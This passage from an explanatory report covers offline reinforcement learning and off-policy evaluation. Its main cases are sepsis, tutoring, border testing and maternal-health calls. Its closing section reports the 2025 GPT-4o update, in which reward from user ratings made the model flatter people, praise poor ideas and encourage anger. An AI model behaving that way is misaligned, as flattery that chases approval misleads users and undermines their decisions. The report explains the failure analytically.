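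Their 2018 paper recommends examining the weights, restricting policies to actions that doctors have often taken, and having clinicians review every stage of the work. Its experiments show why review matters. The group sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and used the clusters as states. Starting the sorting from a different random point produced policies that agreed with the original one on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. Another program recommended too much mechanical ventilation because it had no other way to treat very sick patients, and the problem disappeared when the group gave it more treatments to choose from.

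More recent work adds further tests:

- **Concentration of weights.** *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample of 1.0 out of 500 for one learned policy. A single patient had 499.9 of the 500 units of weight.
- **Distance from current practice.** *ClinSDT* (2026) reports that its sepsis policy picked the recorded treatment 47 per cent of the time and went outside the range of usual practice in about 5 per cent of cases. It also matched the doctors' overall spread of treatments almost exactly, but this is weak evidence, since shuffling the doctors' choices among patients would leave the spread unchanged.
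- **Sensitivity to assumptions.** Zhao recommends varying the reward, the assumed amount of hidden confounding and the mix of patients, and testing on later years and other hospitals. A random split of one hospital's records can't reveal a change in practice.

Rhee combines several such tests into a six-step checklist, which includes a minimum effective sample of 10 per cent. The effective sample in Rhee's stroke data was 0.21 per cent, despite 44,894 patients and only two decisions each, because doctors rarely chose some of the treatments. FQE at first showed a small but statistically significant gain over the doctors, and a standard calculation suggested that only a very strong hidden confounder could explain it. Rhee then subtracted the part of each patient's outcome that a model could predict from their condition on arrival, and the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which is compatible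 with zero.

In principle, the subtraction shouldn't affect a comparison of two policies, because patients arrive in the same condition under either. But it removed most of the gain, which suggests that FQE had not fully adjusted for severity, even though the registry recorded it. However, the result comes from one registry and is reported in a preprint by a single author at a company. Rhee also estimates that the subtraction could remove up to 27 per cent of a real benefit.

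### When records can be informative

Defenders of off-policy evaluation can accept all these failures and reply that most involve policies far from what doctors do. The 2018 paper calls intensive-care records "a gold mine of information" and argues that it would be unethical not to use data that could improve patients' health. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice rather than discovering new treatments.

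The mathematics supports them. Suppose doctors choose treatments A and B equally often at each of ten decisions, and a new policy chooses A somewhat more often. The table gives the effective sample size from 2,531 records.

| New policy's chance of choosing A | Weight for each A and each B | Effective sample after ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 and 1 | 2,531 |
| 60 per cent | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1,710 |
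| 75 per cent | 1.5 and 0.5 | 272 |
| 90 per cent | 1.8 and 0.2 | 18 |
| 100 per cent | 2 and 0 | 2.5 |

A hospital could therefore evaluate a shift to 60 per cent fairly precisely, even with records that contain almost no information about the effect of always choosing A. However, a small shift usually brings a small benefit, which is harder to distinguish from chance. If the hospital did adopt the shift, its new records would contain more examples of A, and it could use them to evaluate a further change.

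Even a policy close to the doctors' own can be misjudged if the records omit the doctors' reasons. Suppose the hospital that doesn't record severity tossed a coin for each patient, as in the earlier trial. According to the records, this is exactly what the doctors already do, so every weight is 1, the effective sample is the full 10,000, and the estimated survival equals the doctors' own. The policy would pass every check on the weights, yet it would cause the same 300 extra deaths per 10,000 patients as the trial did.

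Some settings, such as health apps, meet the conditions better than intensive care does. An app can record everything its software used to choose a message and the probability of each choice, and it can often measure the response quickly. Even there, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates each reply as a separate decision and makes no claim about the value of a policy over a long conversation. Zhao sees a narrower use for hospital records, in finding promising treatment patterns and ruling out policies with too little support in the data before a trial exposes patients to them.

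## Sepsis treatment as the most studied test

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a program that learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis. Most later researchers copied parts of its design, and others have criticised its data, timing and evaluation. This later work shows which of the errors described so far occur in real medical data, and which are ordinary mistakes in handling that data.

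Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors can give intravenous fluids, vasopressors, or both. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but too much fluid makes tissues swell. Komorowski and colleagues argued that existing practice was probably harming some patients.

### How the AI Clinician learned

The program, called the AI Clinician, used the records of 96,000 American intensive-care patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. It learned from those in MIMIC-III, a database covering one hospital in Boston, and its developers checked the result on those in eICU, a database covering many hospitals.

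The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorted the measurements from each step into 750 groups, which served as the states. Each action combined one of five fluid dose levels with one of five vasopressor dose levels. This gives 25 actions and 18,750 state-action pairs, many of which rarely or never occurred under the doctors' treatment.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a later version of these levels, listed below for a four-hour step.

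| Level | Total fluid in four hours | Highest vasopressor dose, in micrograms per kilogram per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Under 500 ml | Under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 ml to just under 1 litre | 0.08 to just under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 litre to just under 2 litres | 0.20 to just under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 litres or more | 0.45 or more |

A litre of fluid counts as the same action whether the patient receives it in 20 minutes or over the whole four hours. A patient who needs a high vasopressor dose for ten minutes has the same recorded action as one who needs it throughout.

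The AI Clinician's returns ranged from −100 to +100, depending on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Without discounting, an average return of 60 would mean that 80 per cent survived. Komorowski and colleagues found the best policy by *policy iteration*. The program starts with some policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Policy iteration solves the same Bellman equation as Q-learning, but it needs the probability of each next state, which the program estimated by counting what had followed each action in the records. If doctors reacted to something that wasn't in the chart, these estimates reflect associations rather than the effects of treatment.

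Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the program's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of the doctors'. They also reported that mortality in the second database was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the program would have chosen. Gottesman's group had already shown that random doses can produce the same pattern, so this comparison adds little evidence beyond the estimated value.

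### The first critics

In February 2019, Jeter and several colleagues examined the study in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They complained that the size and complexity of medical data sets had let many researchers make claims for machine learning with little oversight. Sun and Tang report that they also objected that four-hour steps may be too coarse to capture rapid changes in a patient's condition.

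A simple calculation supports the second objection. If a patient's blood pressure is 75 for most of a four-hour step but falls to 45 for half an hour, the average is 71. A doctor would treat the fall as an emergency, but the program's data would show a patient with tolerable blood pressure who received a large dose of vasopressor for no apparent reason.

The developers described their methods in more detail a month later, after several people had reviewed the work. In *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues maintained that the work showed how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations from intensive-care data. The developers and their critics overlapped, since Komorowski, Celi and their co-author Faisal also helped write the 2019 guidelines with Gottesman.

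### A state that already contains the treatment

A more basic problem is the order of events within each step. Suppose a patient has dangerously low blood pressure at 8:00. Doctors start a vasopressor at 8:30, and the pressure is normal by noon. If a program summarises the period from 8:00 to 12:00 as one state and one action, the state includes the improvement the drug produced. The program then learns from this patient as if the doctors had treated someone whose pressure was nearly normal.

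An invented hospital illustrates the damage. It has the same survival rates as the hospital that didn't record severity, but it measures everything that matters. Half of its patients arrive with low blood pressure and half with normal pressure. Doctors give a vasopressor to 90 per cent of the patients with low pressure and 10 per cent of the others, and the drug always restores normal pressure within four hours. The table shows how many patients survive, grouped by their pressure before the decision and, separately, by their pressure at the end of the step.

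| Blood pressure used as the state | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision: normal | 475 of 500 (0.95) | 4,050 of 4,500 (0.90) |
| Before the decision: low | 2,700 of 4,500 (0.60) | 200 of 500 (0.40) |
| End of the step: normal | 3,175 of 5,000 (0.635) | 4,050 of 4,500 (0.90) |
| End of the step: low | No patients | 200 of 500 (0.40) |

The first two rows correctly show that the drug helps everyone. In the third row, the drug appears to cut survival by 26.5 percentage points, because the treated group now includes 4,500 patients who were in danger before the drug worked. The fourth row contains no treated patients, since nobody who received the drug still had low pressure at the end.

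A cautious program that avoids untried treatments would therefore withhold the drug from everyone, and 65 per cent of patients would survive instead of 77.5 per cent. Q-learning reached the same harmful policy when severity was missing from the records, but here the chart was complete and the error came from how the analyst summarised it. Analysts made a version of the same mistake in the HIV example, where they compared patients after an earlier dose had already changed their CD4 counts.

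*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, 2026) examines this kind of misalignment in sepsis research. The recommended correction is to take the state from one step and the treatment from the next, so that no measurement in the state comes after the treatment it is supposed to explain. Sun and Tang use this correction.

### When the correction reverses cause and effect

The correction creates a new problem, which Frost, Vaidya and Harris measured in intensive-care patients receiving insulin (*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, 2026). Suppose a nurse finds high blood glucose at 9:00 and raises the insulin dose at 9:14. With four-hour steps starting at 8:00, the corrected state for this decision covers 4:00 to 8:00, so it leaves out the reading that prompted the change. The 9:00 reading goes into the next state, where it looks like a result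 of the insulin. A program could learn from such records that insulin raises blood glucose.

Frost and colleagues looked for this pattern in the records of 12,238 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They found 39,342 cases in which staff increased insulin after a high reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which they reduced or stopped it after a low one, with a median delay of eight minutes. Grouping the data into steps reversed the apparent order in more than 70 per cent of cases, even when the steps were only one hour long. This is about what we would expect from the delays, since two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour step 77 per cent of the time and in the same four-hour step 94 per cent of the time.

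Frost and colleagues then measured how much such errors matter when a program takes control. They used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for testing insulin-control programs. A program trained online with PPO stood in for a competent doctor, making decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Three offline methods then learned from its records, one by imitating its decisions and two by using cautious forms of Q-learning.

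Each method learned from the original records and from versions with steps of ten minutes, two hours and four hours. Frost and colleagues trained each combination 50 times and tested it on simulated patients that it hadn't encountered before. They obtained the following results:

- Both forms of Q-learning did best with the original records, and clearly outperformed the simulated doctor.
- With ten-minute steps, only one method improved on the doctor, and only modestly.
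- With four-hour steps, every method did worse than the doctor, and up to 60 per cent worse than programs trained on the original records.

On records grouped into two-hour or four-hour steps, fitted Q-evaluation would not have revealed the policies' errors. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, because it learned from the same distorted histories as they had. Its estimates were reasonably accurate on the original records and the ten-minute version.

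Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real times of decisions. The target in the Q-learning update then becomes

r + γ^Δt maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r includes the rewards earned in between. With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten minutes, for example, the program multiplies the value of a state one hour away by 0.99⁶, or 0.94. The state can now include everything up to the moment of the decision and nothing after it.

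The simulated loss of 60 per cent isn't a forecast for sepsis. The simulated doctor made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors tend to act soon after a patient gets worse, and a simulated diabetic has far fewer measurements than a patient in intensive care. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that both features may have made their programs unusually sensitive. But the simulation shows that poor time-keeping alone can make a method do worse than the doctor it learned from, when it would otherwise do better.

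### Whether shorter steps would help

Four-hour time steps became standard in sepsis research mainly because the AI Clinician used them. Of 13 studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps, two used only one-hour steps and one compared the two. In that 2021 comparison, step length substantially changed the learned policy.

Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. To make the comparison fair, they used the same patients throughout and scaled fluid doses to the length of the step. They also translated each policy's actions so that they could evaluate it on records with a different step length. For example, a policy with four-hour steps repeats its action four times on hourly records.

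The reward was 100 for each survivor and 0 for each death, so the estimated value of a policy is the percentage of patients expected to survive. The doctors' policy had a value of 94.1. The table shows results for the more stable of two versions of the learning method, estimated by weighted importance sampling on about 2,750 test patients.

| Policy's step | Estimated survival, hourly records | Effective sample, hourly records | Estimated survival, four-hour records | Effective sample, four-hour records |
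|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall, but the evidence for this is weak. The four-hour policy has the highest figure on hourly records, although its effective sample of 26 is too small for much confidence. On four-hour records, the first three policies are almost identical. The 95 per cent intervals also overlap widely. On hourly records, the one-hour policy's interval runs from 93.5 to 97.9 and the eight-hour policy's from 91.6 to 96.4. The ranking of the step lengths also changed with the other version of the learning method.

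Shorter steps also mean more decisions, so fewer records match a policy from beginning to end. Suppose a policy's recommendations match the doctors' decisions 95 per cent of the time, independently at each step. About 54 per cent of two-day records would then match the policy throughout with four-hour steps, but only 9 per cent would with hourly steps.

Sun and Tang add that their policies chose treatments very differently from the doctors, which may limit the policies' usefulness even where the estimated survival is higher. They also had to leave out patients with less than eight hours of data, who could differ from the rest.

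### When to start vasopressin

Some later studies address narrower questions than the AI Clinician did. The OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start vasopressin, a drug that doctors usually add when norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor, isn't enough. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* reports that starting vasopressin earlier, at a lower dose of norepinephrine and with less organ failure, reduced the odds of death in hospital by 19 per cent compared with usual care.

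Odds are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors, so the reduction in deaths is smaller than 19 per cent. If 40 per cent of patients would have died under usual care, the odds would fall from 0.67 to 0.54 and about 35 per cent would die, which is one fewer death for every 20 patients.

The estimate comes from hospital records, and a fairly modest hidden factor could account for it. For example, more attentive teams may start vasopressin early and also find the source of infection sooner. With mortality of 40 per cent, such a factor could explain the whole difference if it were about one and a half times as common among patients treated early and patients without it were about one and a half times as likely to die. No one has shown that such a factor exists, but one of that size would be hard to rule out.

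Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician interviewed by CHEST Physician, accepts the finding about early vasopressin but says it does not show that reinforcement learning makes the decision better than doctors do. She notes that treatment guidelines already favour starting vasopressin while the norepinephrine dose is still low. This agreement with the guidelines makes the rule more believable but a smaller discovery.

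The rule has a practical advantage over the AI Clinician's policy. A trial could test it directly, because doctors can understand it and it involves one main decision per patient. The trial would need about 1,470 patients per group to detect a fall in mortality from 40 to 35 per cent, by the formula used earlier for comparing survival rates.

### Steroids and the patients left out

Doctors also disagree about steroids in sepsis. The drugs reduce inflammation but can weaken the body's defence against infection, and studies have found benefits, no effect and harm. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a program on the records of 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV to choose a daily dose. The program used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments with few or no examples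 in the records. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the value of the program's policy at 1.94 and the doctors' policy at 1.84. The program would have given steroids to fewer patients than the doctors did.

These values can't be average returns under the reward that Zhang and colleagues describe. The final reward was +1 for a patient who survived and −1 for one who died. In the Boston records, 38.6 per cent died, so the doctors' average final reward was 0.614 − 0.386 = 0.23. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding small daily rewards for improvements in organ function and blood glucose, of at most 0.15 a day. Even if every patient had received the maximum on all seven days, the doctors' average would have been only 1.28. Because the evaluation overstated the doctors' average return, which can be calculated directly from the records, its difference of 0.10 between the two policies is poor evidence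 that steroids should be given less often.

Another problem with Zhang and colleagues' study of steroid doses is that it excluded everyone who had no record of receiving a steroid. A patient who went without steroids at first therefore enters the data only by surviving long enough to receive them later. Epidemiologists call the resulting error *immortal time bias*.

Suppose steroids have no effect. Of 2,000 patients, half receive them on the first day, and doctors plan to treat the rest on the fifth. In each half, 100 patients die on the fourth day and 200 die later, so true survival is 70 per cent in both. But the study leaves out the 100 patients in the second half who died on the fourth day, because they never received steroids. Survival in that half then appears to be 700 of 900, or 78 per cent, and waiting looks eight percentage points better than treating at once.

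The bias would favour what the program learned, which was to use steroids less and, for some patients, to start them later. The recommendation could still be right, and the size of the bias in the real data is unknown. But an analyst would need to repeat the study with the untreated patients included before using the result to justify delaying steroids.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The records may omit doctors' judgement, decisions about antibiotics and efforts to remove the source of infection. Daily time steps can miss a patient's rapid decline, and the reward does not account for some side effects of steroids, such as new infections. The researchers describe the policy as a source of hypotheses, not as a causal rule for treatment.

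They also found that patients with higher estimated returns survived more often. This shows that the program can distinguish sicker patients from healthier ones, as any good severity score can, but not that changing a patient's dose would change the outcome.

### Trying a policy on another hospital's records

The AI Clinician and the steroid program were both tested on eICU records to check whether a policy learned in Boston would work elsewhere. This test helps show whether a program has memorised the habits of one hospital, but it does little to guard against confounding. If doctors everywhere give a drug mainly to patients who look worse than their charts suggest, both sets of records will contain the same bias, and the second will appear to confirm the error learned from the first.

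The steroid study also shows that a policy can differ more from normal practice when researchers apply it in a new place. The table gives the share of patients receiving steroids on their first day in intensive care.

| Records | Doctors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, 3,070 patients | 62.8% | 55.4% |
| eICU, 372 patients | 46.5% | 21.5% |

In Boston the program would have treated patients roughly as often as the doctors did overall. In eICU it would have treated fewer than half as many patients as the doctors did, although the eICU patients had more severe organ failure on average. The program's estimated advantage over the doctors was still about the same, at 0.11 compared with 0.10.

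An evaluation should become less certain as a policy departs further from the recorded treatments, especially with only 372 patients. The estimated gain was also nearly the same for patients with mild, moderate and severe organ failure. That is surprising for a policy meant to fit the dose to the patient, and would be consistent with an error that affects all the estimates alike.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the patients from the two databases on a simplified map of their measurements, and the two groups largely overlapped. They acknowledge that this overlap can't prove the policy will transfer. Two hospitals can have patients with similar measurements but use different antibiotics or start intensive care at different stages of the illness.

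### Which errors a causal model would prevent

Critics of standard reinforcement learning can cite sepsis as a case where ignoring causes misled researchers, though a causal model would have prevented only some of the problems.

| Problem | Would a causal model prevent it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors react to something missing from the chart | It shows what is missing but can't supply it | Better records, an instrument, bounds or a trial |
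| The state includes effects of the treatment | Yes, if the model gives every measurement a time | Use only measurements from before the decision |
| Grouping puts the reason for a treatment after the treatment | Not by itself | Keep the original times |
| The study includes only patients who eventually received the drug | Yes | Select patients by facts available at the first decision |
| An average hides a brief crisis | No | Shorter steps, or the worst reading as well as the average |
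| Estimated returns are higher than the rewards allow | No | Compare the doctors' estimated return with their actual results |

The timing error is the critics' best example. In a causal diagram, early blood pressure influences the choice of drug, and the drug influences later blood pressure. An analyst who drew this would see that the later reading is an effect of the treatment and doesn't belong in the state. However, a diagram with a single box labelled "blood pressure" would hide the problem, because the benefit comes from thinking about when each thing happened.

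The reversed insulin readings are harder to catch this way. An analyst could draw a correct diagram in which glucose influences insulin and insulin influences later glucose. But if the software has already filed the 9:00 reading as later glucose, the analyst will fit that model to data in the wrong order.

An analyst can catch both errors without a diagram by using Schulte and Poupart's condition of executability, which requires that the learner could have carried out the doctors' policy using its own inputs. Four-hour averages fail this condition because the nurse who raised the insulin at 9:14 was reacting to a number that the program didn't yet have. Grouping the data can therefore create confounding in records that originally had none. This supports the defenders' view that the source of the data is what matters, but the analyst also has to preserve the information that guided each decision.

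The problem in the first row of the table remains the most difficult. When doctors and a family agree to stop aggressive treatment, for example, the doctors lower the doses and the patient soon dies. If the chart doesn't record the agreement, a program may conclude that lowering the dose caused the death. More careful time-keeping wouldn't correct this, because the program would still lack the reason for the change.

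### What trials on patients have found

Few researchers have tested policies of this kind on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 used only old records, two used simulators and three included a prospective trial on people. The three trials concerned type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery, not sepsis. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, likewise describe most of the evidence on AI-guided fluids as retrospective and say that such guidance still needs testing in patients.

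The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Randomised trials that did not involve AI provide some indirect evidence about this approach. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trial in intensive care in which patients assigned to less fluid died about as often as those who received usual care. In another trial, emergency patients received either less fluid with earlier vasopressors or more fluid. Mortality was again similar, and the organisers stopped the trial after enrolling about two-thirds of the planned patients because it was unlikely to find a difference.

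These results make it unlikely that shifting every patient towards vasopressors would have a large benefit. They don't refute the AI Clinician, whose advice varied from patient to patient. A policy could help some patients by giving them less fluid and others by giving them more, even if the average effect of less fluid were zero.

Another trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, adjusted treatment to the individual without using a learned policy. Doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and started vasopressors early in those whose blood vessels had lost their tone. Patients treated this way received less fluid and needed organ support for less time than those in the comparison group. Doctors can test the response to fluid at the bedside by raising a patient's legs, which briefly returns blood to the heart, and measuring whether the heart pumps more. This test is a small,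 reversible experiment on the individual patient, and its result can be lost when a program reduces four hours of care to one state and one action.

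## What happened when learned policies were put into use

Learned policies for treating sepsis have mostly been tested only on recorded patient data, but other learned policies have been used in schools, clinics, airports and chatbots. Some brought clear gains, while the makers of one update withdrew it within days. The most informative cases are those where someone also measured the results of a different policy.

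### A fractions tutor

Researchers in this field have been interested in teaching since the 1960s. A student's knowledge is hidden and a tutor sees only right and wrong answers, so choosing the next exercise is a POMDP. Richard Smallwood's 1962 thesis on teaching machines led his student Edward Sondik to work out much of the theory of POMDPs.

Doroudi, in *Where's The Reward?*, describes two experiments with a computer tutor that teaches fractions to fourth and fifth graders. He and his colleagues fitted a model of learning to the records of more than 1,000 students. The tutor had chosen most of these students' exercises at random, so the records were largely free of the confounding that affects hospital charts. The team used the model to design policies that adapt to each student, then simulated the policies on the same model. The experiment that followed compared five policies with more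 than 300 students. The table gives average scores on the final test, out of 16.

| | Fixed curriculum | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the model used to design the policy | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Forecast of a model that tracks each skill separately | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Forecast of a neural network | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Actual result | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The forecast for the fixed curriculum was nearly right, but the forecast for the adaptive policy was 4.2 points too high. Scores typically varied by about 2.6 points from one student to another, so if each policy had about 60 students, the margin of error on the difference of −0.6 points is about 0.9 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the adaptive policy was worse, but it rules out a gain close to the predicted 3.2 points.

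Part of the error arose because the estimate came from the same model as the policy, which usually makes an estimate too optimistic. The simulation also assumed that every student would complete 40 exercises. Students on the fixed curriculum completed about 48 on average, because it used a quick type of exercise, while students under the other policies averaged 28 or fewer. The extra practice may have made up for the fixed curriculum's lack of adaptation.

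After this disappointment, the team calculated the forecasts in the second and third rows. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) presents the method, which simulates each policy under several models of learning to find one that does well in all of them. The neural network's forecasts would have been a warning, since they ranked the fixed curriculum first.

The team used this method to choose a policy for the next experiment. The new policy gave students the quickest exercises first and skipped those whose skills they had probably mastered. The models predicted gains of 0.31 to 2.23 points, with most predicting at least one point. But in an experiment with 220 students, those under the new policy averaged 7.97, compared with 8.12 for those on the fixed curriculum.

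All the models had left out the effect of previous practice on how long an exercise takes. They took the time for each exercise from the earlier records, where students had often reached the quick exercises after a lot of practice. When the new policy put those exercises at the start, students worked through them much more slowly, and the models' forecasts failed. The new students also differed from those in the earlier records.

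### When tutoring policies have worked

Doroudi's slides also review 27 experiments that compared a learned teaching policy with another way of choosing lessons. In 14 of them, the learned policy was significantly better. Two found a benefit only for weaker students, two found that the policy beat some alternatives but not others, and nine found no significant difference. However, seven of the 14 successful experiments compared the policy only with random lessons or other learned policies.

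Results were best for simple material such as vocabulary, where psychologists already had good models of memory. In 1972 Richard Atkinson tested a program that taught German words. It classed each word as unknown to the student, known temporarily or known permanently, and chose the word most likely to become permanently known after one more presentation. Compared with students who had studied the words in random order, students who used the program did 108 per cent better on a delayed test, and students who chose their own words did 53 per cent better.

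Learned policies succeeded less often in classrooms. By the end of 2018, researchers had tested them there in 15 experiments, and the learned policy was significantly better in only three. In four others, the benefit depended on the student's ability. Mathematics is harder to model than vocabulary because what a student can learn next depends on what they have already understood. Classroom students also learn from their teachers and homework, which the program can't observe.

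Larger data sets and simpler decisions have produced better results. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), Mandel, Liu and colleagues tested policies for a fractions game on 2,000 students. The learned policy improved their reward measure by 32 per cent and beat both a random policy and one designed by an expert. However, the reward was based on how far students progressed in the game, not on how much they learned about fractions.

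In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used bandit methods to decide which hint or other help to offer after a wrong answer. They assessed 43,000 forms of help with data from a million students, then tested the resulting policies in 166,000 practice sessions and found significant improvements. The help that most improved a student's next answer wasn't always the best for the rest of the session, so they had to choose which outcome to optimize for each question. Tailoring the help to individual students seemed to add little benefit.

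### Testing travellers at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only a fraction of them for COVID-19. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes Eva, the system that decided whom to test. The government used it at all 40 points of entry from August to November.

Travellers filled in a form before they arrived, giving their age, sex and place of departure. Eva used recent test results to estimate the infection rate for each type of traveller. When a type had few results, Eva moved its estimate towards the average for similar types. It then divided each day's tests between types with high estimated rates and types whose rates were still uncertain. Laboratories returned the results within about two days, and Eva updated its estimates.

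The government didn't run a randomised comparison, so Bastani and colleagues reweighted the test results, as in importance sampling, to estimate how many infected travellers other policies would have found. In August and September, Eva found about 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. It found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies that chose travellers by their countries' published case, death or positive-test rates.

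Off-policy evaluation is much more reliable here than in intensive care. Eva chose travellers using information on their forms, so no hidden factor influenced both the choice of traveller and the test result. Each decision involved one test, so there was no long sequence of decisions to match. A test also reveals an infection without causing it. However, the estimates cover only infections found at the border. Estimating how many later cases Eva prevented requires further assumptions about how travellers would have spread the virus.

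Eva is evidence for learning by acting, but it isn't standard deep reinforcement learning. Its designers built a statistical model of infection rates and required the system to keep collecting data on neglected groups.

Businesses have used methods closer to standard reinforcement learning. Whittlestone and colleagues list Facebook notifications, electronic trading at J.P. Morgan and the cooling of Google's data centres among the early applications. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested a program in two commercial buildings and reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent over the existing controls. A cooling plant's sensors record nearly everything its controller reacts to, which avoids a major problem with medical records.

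### Phone calls to mothers in India

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers by phone. Many stop listening. A call from a health worker can get some of them to listen again, but the charity can make only a limited number of these calls each week.

Researchers treated the choice as a *restless bandit* problem, in which each option can change whether or not the decision-maker selects it. Here the options are the mothers, who may start or stop listening even if nobody calls them. Suppose one mother has a 90 per cent chance of listening next week without a call and 95 per cent with one. A second has a 10 per cent chance without a call and 12 per cent with one, and a third has 30 per cent without and 60 per cent with. The program should call the third mother because a call raises her chance the most, although the second is the most likely to stop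 listening. It also has to consider later weeks, so it gives each mother an index of the long-term benefit of calling her now and selects those with the highest values.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) reports a seven-week trial in which 23,003 women were randomly assigned to three groups. The program chose whom to call in the first group, health workers called women in a fixed rotation in the second, and the third received only recorded messages. The program's group had about 30 per cent fewer drops in engagement than the group without calls. The rotation brought no significant improvement, so the benefit came from choosing the right women to call and not just from making calls.

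*Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma et al., 2023) reports a later trial, which studied 9,000 women for six weeks. One program, of the type that had succeeded in the first trial, learned to predict the women's behaviour as accurately as possible and then planned the calls. Another learned predictions that would lead to good decisions about whom to call, even if they were less accurate overall. Only the second program significantly reduced the loss of engagement.

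Listening to messages is only a stand-in for health. Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) surveyed mothers and found evidence that the extra listening improved their knowledge of pregnancy and infant care. This makes a health benefit more plausible, but the survey didn't measure illness or deaths.

### Learned policies in randomised medical trials

*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette et al., 2022) tested a program that kept learning while in use, in a trial with 278 American veterans who had chronic back pain. All the patients were offered ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. The comparison group was offered a 45-minute session with a therapist every week. For the other group, the program chose each week between a full session, a 15-minute session and a recorded message from the therapist.

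After three months, disability was no worse in the group whose therapy the program had scheduled. After six months, 37 per cent of that group had a meaningful reduction in disability, compared with 19 per cent of the other group, and the program had used less than half as much therapist time. The trial tested the learning together with other features, including daily automated calls in which patients reported their progress, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the learning.

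In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (2024), Lauffenburger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people with diabetes to receive either text messages chosen by a learning program or no messages. The messages raised the share of medication that patients took by 13.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). This is good evidence that the texts helped, but ordinary reminders might have worked just as well. A third group that received randomly chosen messages would have shown whether the program's choices made a difference.

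Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used a learned policy to set insulin doses for 16 hospital patients. The patients' average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, with no severe episodes of low glucose. The result suggests that doctors could use the policy under supervision. But the study had no comparison group, and glucose often falls in hospital under ordinary treatment, so the policy may not have caused the improvement.

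### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version began to flatter people, praising poor ideas, encouraging anger and supporting impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers had trained the model with reinforcement learning on several combined rewards, and for this update they added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI concluded that the combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

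An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.80 on the original reward and 0.60 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.50 and 0.95. Training on the original reward alone would favor the honest answer. If developers weight the two scores equally, the honest answer gets 0.70 and the flattering one 0.725, so training makes the model more flattering.

The new version did well in offline evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's pre-release checks didn't include a test for flattery. The company released it because of the users' response.

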